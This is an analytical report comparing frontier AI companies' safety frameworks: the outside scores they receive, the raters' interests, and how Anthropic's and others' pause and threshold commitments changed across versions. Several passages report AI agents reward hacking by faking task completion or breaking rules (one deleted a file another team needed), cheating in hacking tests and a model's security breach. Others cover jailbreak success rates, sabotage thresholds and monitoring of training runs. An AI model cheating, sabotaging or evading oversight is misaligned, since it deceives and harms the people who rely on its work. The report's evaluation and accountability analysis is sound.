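| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
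| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | |
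| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 47% |

These scores are low, and no company reaches 50 per cent in any group. But a low score shouldn't be read as a failing exam mark. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that nuclear engineers worked out over decades. The scores also describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

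The peer ceiling is probably the most useful number in the study. It is the score a company would get if it copied the best provision in any rival's framework on every criterion. The paper's summary gives it as 51 per cent, but the results section gives 54. The difference comes from the analysis group. The summary uses OpenAI's score alone, 28 per cent, while the results section uses 39 per cent, which combines the best answers from all twelve companies. The combined score matches the definition, so 54 is correct.

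A company could therefore score three times the median using only promises that some company has already made, which makes it hard for low-scoring companies to claim that such promises are impractical. Anthropic specified how often it would test its models, both in elapsed time and in added computing power, and scored 100 per cent on that criterion. Naver promised a test every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold, and scored 90 per cent. Seven companies scored 10 per cent or less. Amazon spent nearly three pages on how it protects its models from theft, including the encryption standards it uses, and scored 74 per cent for protection against theft, while xAI and Naver scored 0.

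Developers could quickly copy the missing paragraphs into their frameworks without changing anything else. Stelling and colleagues say the safety benefit depends on better frameworks being associated with lower risk, which is a demanding condition.

The ceiling also marks the limit of what companies can learn from each other. In governance it is 75 per cent, perhaps because companies can adopt risk officers and audit committees, which have long existed elsewhere. In analysis it is 39 per cent, so a company needs only to improve on weak answers to outdo its rivals. Competition on these scores could therefore improve governance provisions quickly while leaving the hardest questions unresolved.

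### What no company has promised

Even the highest scores for analysis are low, largely because of risk tolerance. The numbers that Siméon Campos asked for in 2023 were still missing two years later. Stelling and colleagues, who include Campos, gave Meta the highest score for defining a tolerance, at 22 per cent. OpenAI defines severe harm fairly concretely, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what chance of such harm it would accept. No company scored more than 10 per cent for combining the severity of an outcome with its probability.

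A framework pairs a capability threshold with a safeguard, and a company should be able to show that the pair keeps risk below some limit. It cannot do this if it has never stated the limit. Companies also rarely put numbers on the thresholds. OpenAI did so for AI self-improvement, where the trigger is a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company sets comparable numbers for its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company could, for example, aim to let fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to trick a model past its restrictions succeed.

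Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on looking for unknown risks. The usual method is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of risks to look for. Amazon and G42 indicate that such testing may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three commits to a process for finding new categories of risk. Most companies already list loss of control as a risk, but the scores for measures against it are hardly better, with a median of 6 per cent.

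The lack of independent oversight affects accountability most directly. Only Anthropic documents a role like an executive risk officer, so the median score for having one is 0. Seven of the twelve companies score 0 on involving internal auditors, and all twelve score 0 on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. An evaluator who can't be sure of reporting results freely is a weak forum in Bovens's sense.

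Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better at helping companies refine their own practice than at helping outsiders hold them to account. One reason is that the wording leaves companies discretion. xAI, for instance, "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges the risk "material and unjustifiable". Another is that companies measure themselves against each other. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies whose frameworks indicate that they consider how much risk their models add to that of competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Scorers cannot judge this standard in advance because it will depend on what competitors release later.

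### How far rank depends on weights

Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score. In the other three groups OpenAI scores 32, 28 and 38 per cent and Anthropic 26, 21 and 41, so OpenAI's average without governance is more than three points higher. SaferAI gives governance 25 per cent of the total weight. Anthropic would stay ahead of OpenAI with any governance weight above about 19 per cent, if the other three groups shared the rest equally.

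Meta and Google DeepMind tie exactly when governance scores are left out. Meta is ahead in the full table because it scored 15 per cent on governance and Google DeepMind scored 12, both poor results. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would pass Meta. G42 drops from third place to fifth when governance is left out.

Weighting the four categories equally is itself a choice. Someone who cares mainly about accountability has a good reason to count governance for more than a quarter of the score, because a threshold is worth little if nobody has the power to enforce it. Governance would count for less to someone who thinks that committees are easy to announce.

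The wider gaps in score don't depend on how the four groups are weighted. Anthropic's lowest group score is 21 per cent, and Magic, Naver and Cohere scored no higher than 18 per cent in any group, so all three would rank below Anthropic under any weighting. The study's scores are reliable enough to distinguish a serious document from a thin one, but not to establish which company came first.

### A panel instead of a formula

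The Future of Life Institute used a quite different method for its AI Safety Index. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies, including three Chinese ones and the French company Mistral. Its 37 indicators go well beyond frameworks and fall into six domains, from current harms to whistleblowing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in the domains they knew about.

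The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and averaged the six domains to get an overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential. This method lets experts give weight to things a checklist would miss, but outsiders can't retrace a grade as they can with SaferAI's.

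For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies have published no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba still got a D-, partly because reviewers recognised that they have dedicated safety teams, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. SaferAI leaves out companies that have published no framework, which is a little unfair to Cohere, because it came last among only those that had published one.

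The overall scores were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI, 2.01 for Google DeepMind and 1.32 for Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba followed with 0.88 and 0.87, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

The numerical scores are safer to rely on than the letter grades. For example, OpenAI scored 2.28, which the institute's table lists as a C with a downward arrow and the accompanying text lists as a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI had a C+ and a score of 2.31, only 0.03 points higher. The institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the two editions, so we can't infer anything about OpenAI from a drop this small.

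Anthropic's grade for its framework rose instead, from a C+ in December to a B- in July. Between the two grades, the company dropped its commitment to pause alone, which one reviewer thought had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also credited Anthropic's detailed definitions and its new provisions for outside review. Because the grade is an average, it can rise even when a company drops the promise that many readers cared about most, and readers can't tell from the grade alone that this has happened.

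### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

METR surveyed the same twelve frameworks but did not score them. It lists the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft as including all nine elements it looked for, while SaferAI's scores for these six range from 18 to 34 per cent. METR also found accountability in all twelve documents because it counts stated intentions, whereas SaferAI found hardly any independent oversight.

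METR prints the companies' own wording side by side, so readers can compare details that a score leaves out. On biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic both set their thresholds by the help a model gives to novices. A model reaches the third of Microsoft's four levels if it gives a medium-skilled person meaningful help with a known threat. Google DeepMind asks whether a model's help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model that crosses one of these thresholds might not cross the others, and a reader who sees only percentages would have no reason to ask whether it does.

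Unlike METR, AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, scores mainly what companies do, including how they test their models, what safety research they support and how they prepare for theft by very capable attackers. As of July 2025, Anthropic scored 27 per cent, Google DeepMind 21, OpenAI 17 and Meta 5.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Overall score, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Overall score, AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
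|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 | 21% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 | 3% |

Meta scores a point higher than Google DeepMind in one column and far lower in another. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to differences in the material each rater considers. They read only the frameworks, and Meta's is more explicit about how a catastrophe might happen and how the company will monitor a model after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also count research and model cards.

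AI Lab Watch's weights support this. Google DeepMind leads Meta by about 16 points. Nearly half of that lead comes from risk assessment, where Google DeepMind scored 29 per cent and Meta 1 per cent, and about a quarter comes from support for safety research. In both categories, companies earn marks for work they have done, regardless of what they promise in their frameworks.

But that explanation is incomplete. The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks under SaferAI's four headings, and its reviewers also put Google DeepMind ahead. They liked how it tied its security measures to a scale from the research organisation RAND, and they thought Meta inadequate on chemical and biological risks. A year earlier, in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute had given both companies a D+. Some of the change since then must reflect revised documents. The rest probably comes from different experts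 judging the same text differently, and it is much larger than the one point separating the two companies in SaferAI's table.

### The raters' own interests

Stelling and colleagues disclose in footnotes that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Its rank is poor evidence of how careful it is, even if the scoring wasn't lenient, because a company that consults its assessor beforehand will naturally write a framework that fits the criteria.

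Campos, the critic from 2023, founded SaferAI and was the lead author of the paper that supplied the study's criteria. The study therefore partly measures how far the companies have moved towards his view. That view may well be correct, but a low score will mean little to someone who thinks nuclear power is a bad model for AI.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, and some of its indicators reflect its own activities. They include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Both indicators fall under the information-sharing domain rather than the frameworks domain, but they affect the overall score. METR, for its part, originally proposed the idea of safety frameworks.

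The ratings are also not independent of each other. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though not its scores, and it also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. When all three criticize vague thresholds, they are partly repeating one another.

### From the text to the model

A framework score measures whether a company has written down a process, and the process may still be bad. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that earns good marks for defining its thresholds clearly but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Another might promise an outside audit and hire an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise or independence. A company may also fail to follow its own framework. Conversely, a company with strong safety practices and a short document will score badly. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent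 audits.

One rough check is whether companies with better documents have better-behaved models. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on many companies' models. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that makes a task look done when it isn't, or breaks a rule to finish it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

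OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. The seven best results all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest framework scores, so the documents look like a decent guide to model behaviour so far.

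Google DeepMind's models do not fit the pattern. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8. That is a spread of almost 55 points within one company, while the best models of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are only about 7 points apart. Whether Google DeepMind looks better or worse than xAI depends on which Gemini model is compared. A single score for a company's policy cannot predict such differences between its models.

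Even the rough agreement at the top has other possible explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford both policy staff and careful training, so their money may explain both the good documents and the honest models. Four companies are also a very small sample for inferring a trend, and the framework scores are about a year older than the models.

Tidying a file store is arguably outside the scope of frameworks about weapons and large cyberattacks, although InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Gray Swan has tests closer to the frameworks' subject, in which attackers try to get help with weapons past a model's safeguards. For biological weapons, a single attempt succeeds 2.9 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent with Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the figures are 1.4 and 5.7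 per cent. The two models rank in the same order as in the cheating test. No company has been willing to write numbers of this sort into its framework as targets.

The ranking of the top two companies is less stable. Earlier in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in hacking tests where each task had explicit rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, three OpenAI models broke the rules in 11.4 to 14.1 per cent of runs, compared with 9.1 and 7.8 per cent for two Anthropic models. Gray Swan ranked the two companies in the opposite order. Both sets of results can be correct, because the institute tested older models on different tasks. Readers could not have predicted either order from the companies' frameworks.

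## How the promises have changed between versions

Outside evaluators' scores of these frameworks go out of date quickly because the companies keep rewriting them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. The latest, version 3.4, was current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. The company keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare them to see which promises remain.

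### The original promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on American rules for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of that time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place.

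It also said that staff would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. They would design the tests to give a warning well before the real danger, with a sixfold margin. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures weren't ready, training would stop while staff investigated. After a false alarm, they would write better tests and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model was already past it, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

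People now disagree about how firm this promise was. According to GovAI, Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the old commitments to pause as "implied". The 2023 text gives that some support. Anthropic wrote in it that following its scheme "implies" a commitment to pause, and used the words "implicitly requires" in its announcement. But readers who took the commitment for a promise were correct, because Anthropic also wrote in the policy, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" the security measures in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

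In 2023, Anthropic made only a narrow exception for the actions of rivals. It could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state coming close to causing a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. It would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible. But it wrote in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

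### Exact rules give way to judgement

Version 2.0, from October 2024, was more flexible. Anthropic no longer specified its tests in advance and instead required staff to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. A model's ability to copy itself now only prompted more testing instead of moving it up a level. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

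Some of these changes followed failures to meet the old rules. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track its compliance. It then loosened both rules it had failed to meet. The explanation for the longer interval, that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, is plausible, and a three-day delay is trivial, but a company that simply found its rules inconvenient would make the same change.

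A bigger change was the broader competitor clause in a footnote, which GovAI traces to the second version of the policy. In version 2.2, the clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic then "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and put serious effort into persuading the US government to act. A year earlier, Anthropic had rejected the idea that rivals' dangerous models could excuse its own.

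Anthropic's change log for version 2.0 has a long list of the most notable changes, including the testing interval and even the meaning of the term ASL, but it leaves out the broader competitor clause. GovAI argues that such clauses always made the pause commitment conditional. That is a fair description of the policy from October 2024, but the 2023 emergency exception would hardly ever have applied to ordinary competition.

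Two small updates followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which required it to protect model weights from thieves. The only thieves the standard had previously excluded were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded every insider with standing access to the systems that handle the weights, and anyone who could request temporary access.

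That same month, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections for the first time. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from many users getting past a model's filters, and that few employees could steal the weights. This may well be right, but the company relaxed its standard just as it had to start meeting it.

The pause also came later in a longer procedure. If ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, which Anthropic thought unlikely, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause training equally or more capable models until its security met the standard. As in the first version, a lack of safeguards on a model's use could keep it off the market but would not stop training.

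### What version 3.0 replaced

In February 2026 Anthropic divided its policy into measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did and measures it recommended for the whole industry. The second group includes most of the harder measures, such as security at roughly level 4 on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic had previously required that level of security for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research.

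According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower any safeguard already in force.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |
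| Careless rivals | "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", only in an extreme emergency | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (on the industry recommendations) |
| Preparing for a pause | Manage plans and finances to support one | Run exercises and warn staff that pauses may happen | No equivalent promise |
| Regular assessment | Tests every three months or fourfold increase in effective compute | Full tests after six months of improvements or a fourfold increase | A risk report every three to six months |
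| Security against states | Make theft very expensive for them (ASL-3) | Protection against state-level theft required at the top AI research threshold | Protection against state-level theft recommended for the industry |

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix and apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* rivals with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

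If two rivals were close behind Anthropic, one careful and the other careless, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every rival would have strong safeguards. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for dropping the old commitment and called it "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". The conditional promises therefore cover only easier cases, and Anthropic would use its own judgement in this harder one.

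Anthropic also promised a "significant effort" to match any rival's clearly better safeguard that it could introduce at similar or lower cost, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. GovAI thinks this supports a race to the top and wants other companies to make the same promise. The promise could help spread inexpensive improvements, but it doesn't cover the expensive ones that companies are most tempted to skip.

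Anthropic has also changed its definition of a catastrophe. In 2023 it meant a model directly causing on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The current definition is the most severe potential harms. That sounds like a higher bar, but it has no number, so a reviewer would find it harder to say whether a particular danger counts.

### The threshold that kept moving

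Since February, Anthropic has twice revised the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing it now makes the promises to delay relevant and can trigger a mandatory external review.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. The company would then have to explain how it had made the risks from a model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later, in version 3.0.

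The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6 on the day it made that admission. Its risk reports now cover the same subject. Anthropic kept much of the analysis but gave up the obligation to show that the risk was acceptable.

A model would reach the threshold that remained in version 3.0 if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling overall AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 clarified that it meant overall progress. That is harder to reach, because doubling researchers' productivity won't necessarily double progress.

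In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better methods normally improve AI ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement. In July, version 3.4 clarified that the threshold has not been crossed if AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be but other sources of progress slow down, so the total stays at ninefold. Anthropic's reason is that it thinks the two effects could keep cancelling each other out.

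That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement. It also means AI could take over much of the research without triggering the promised response. Models can also cross the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic admits it has had trouble turning the idea into a workable test, and considers this level of automation plausible as early as 2027.

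It is hard to say whether the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons has become stricter overall. In version 2.2, a model reached it if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Now the model has to be able to replace rare expertise that a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit from perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The team can be less powerful than a state, but the model has to do more for it.

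### What became stronger

Some of the newer provisions require more of Anthropic than anything in the first version. In February, "high-stakes sabotage" became a separate category, covering models that might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only by staff poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those the company has already analysed in public. GovAI thinks covering such models matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

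In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. They get the risk report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them.

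Anthropic staff who suspected a breach used to report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a separate route for complaints about that officer. They can now choose between recipients, one of whom must be an executive who does not report to the officer. But in version 3.4, Anthropic required fewer people to receive the unredacted risk report. It must now go to at least 200 people, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

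Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer lists radiological and nuclear weapons or cyber operations among the dangers it covers. Anthropic had previously kept cyber operations under assessment without setting a formal threshold. Anthropic gives no reason for the removals in the new policy, and GovAI suggests that the company may consider these risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

### The roadmap and its record

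The Frontier Safety Roadmap partly replaces the old requirements. It is a public list of goals with target dates, which Anthropic describes as open to change. Anthropic promises to report whether it met the goals and hopes they will be a forcing function of the kind Karnofsky described.

By 19 October 2026 the log had twelve entries, including one that only corrected a date. The results are decent, though Anthropic itself judged them.

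| Goal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | Completed by April |
| Prototype an extremely secure research environment | Moved from 15 May to 30 September; "broadly achieved", with less work on physical security |
| Report on how keeping user data could improve safeguards | Completed in March; no follow-up goal set |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Completed in July |
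| Build an internal attack team better than the bug bounty | Completed in October, ahead of a January 2027 target |
| Uphold the published principles for Claude's behaviour | Retired in its current form in October |

The attack team goal is the best example of a useful public target, because readers can compare the result with it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, which required the company's own methods to match or beat everything its bug bounty participants could find together. Anthropic built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from its biological weapons bounties, against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic has published only a summary of the result so far.

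The goal on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's name for the model's principles, is harder to judge. The company had been checking samples of its training data against the constitution, but stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less than it had intended. The roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, though on the same page Anthropic still lists measures to uphold the constitution among the things it expects to achieve by the time AI can automate research.

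Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. When it postponed the secure research environment in May, it said it had moved the staff to more urgent security work. That is a good reason if true, but nobody outside the company can check it. The remaining goals include automated investigation of attacks and much closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, both due on 1 January 2027, and a broad upgrade of its security by July. A policy proposal on evaluators who work inside AI companies is due in December 2026, and another on controlling the pace of AI development is due in January 2027.

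### OpenAI and the others

Under its first framework, OpenAI graded each model's risk from low to critical, taking safeguards into account. It could release a model only if the grade was medium or below, and continue developing one only if the grade was high or below. In April 2025 it replaced these grades with two thresholds, High and Critical, and a judgement about whether the safeguards were sufficient. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and gave AI self-improvement its own category.

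The April 2025 version also introduced a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's clause at the time was looser because it could apply before a careless rival had finished its model.

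On 18 August 2026, after a security breach by one of its own models, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin reports that the announcement came with one firm new requirement, that monitoring software watch all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. The software is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. That expense makes the requirement more credible than new text about governance would be. The Critical threshold was still in use in September, when OpenAI applied it to Astra.

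The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, called for pausing development or deployment, or adding further protocols, if a model approached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and made its own adoption of them depend partly on what others did. Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry a year later, so critics who blame it for starting the trend are wrong. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, expanded its approach to misalignment, and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models.

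Meta's framework of February 2025 contains a stronger stopping rule. Meta would stop developing a model that reached its critical level and would not release one at its high level until it had reduced the risk. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, so Meta's model might not count if a rival's already did so. Rivals' models can therefore affect whether the rule applies, even without a separate competitor clause. xAI replaced its February 2025 draft with a final framework in August. SaferAI's scorers noted that the final text contains only a permissive statement that the company "may" shut a system down.

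### Moving goalposts, or learning

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic. He argued that version 3 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied at length, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his defence on this point as a need for flexibility. Amodei also argued that the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety over the past year far outweighed Calvin's list.

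GovAI's reviewers were negative at first but became more positive as they studied the new policy. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a well-known promise would face scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while one that admitted to high risk in a report and then justified going ahead would attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting the reports and the roadmap.

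The companies' best argument for changing their promises is that nobody in 2023 knew enough to write good rules. Anthropic compared its first policy to building an aeroplane while flying it, and warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably look little like the final version. Given that warning, it was reasonable to drop a threshold for self-copying that turned out to be too low. The argument is weaker for the promise to pause, which did not depend on any particular test. Anthropic gave up that promise because of what rivals might do, a problem already familiar in 2023.

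Another argument is that weaker rules can be better if companies keep them. GovAI considers three options Anthropic had. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the competitor clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the danger. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks. GovAI prefers the last option, which seems the best of the three.

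Anthropic could have made other commitments instead, some of which GovAI mentions. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability. Neither would have required it to pause while other developers continued. The competitive disadvantage of pausing explains why Anthropic removed that promise, but not why it put so few firm commitments in its place.

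### What a change log can settle

Readers can trace these changes because Anthropic publishes each new version with a dated summary of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, also has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. Smaller updates come with redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every deleted and inserted word. The summary left out the broader competitor clause of 2024, which a redline would have shown.

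Anthropic's list of versions has redlines (marked-up comparisons with the previous text) for 2.2 and for each update since 3.1, but none for 2.0 or 3.0, which made the largest changes. A redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, so outsiders need a table showing whether each old promise survives, where it now appears, and why it was changed. Anthropic's log covers version 3.0 in two sentences and links to an explanation elsewhere, so GovAI had to work out much of this itself.

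Even a perfect record of the changes would not show why a company made them. Anthropic loosened its testing interval after missing it, narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to apply it, and removed a research threshold when it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it. A company trying to escape its rules would make changes at these times, but so would an honest one, because people usually discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to follow it.

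A change is more convincing if the company announced its doubts about the old rule before that rule became burdensome, or if it tightened another rule of similar importance at the same time. It is less convincing if the new rule permits exactly what the company was about to do, but judging this requires knowing what the company was about to do. A redline dated July shows that Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research, but only someone who had seen the internal results in June could say whether a model was about to cross the old threshold.

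## Whether companies did what they promised

Weakening a promise may change little if the company wasn't keeping it anyway. Several groups have tried to check whether companies kept their promises, mostly by searching public documents for evidence that they did.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and apply AI to society's greatest problems. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same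 issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied each to all sixteen companies. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

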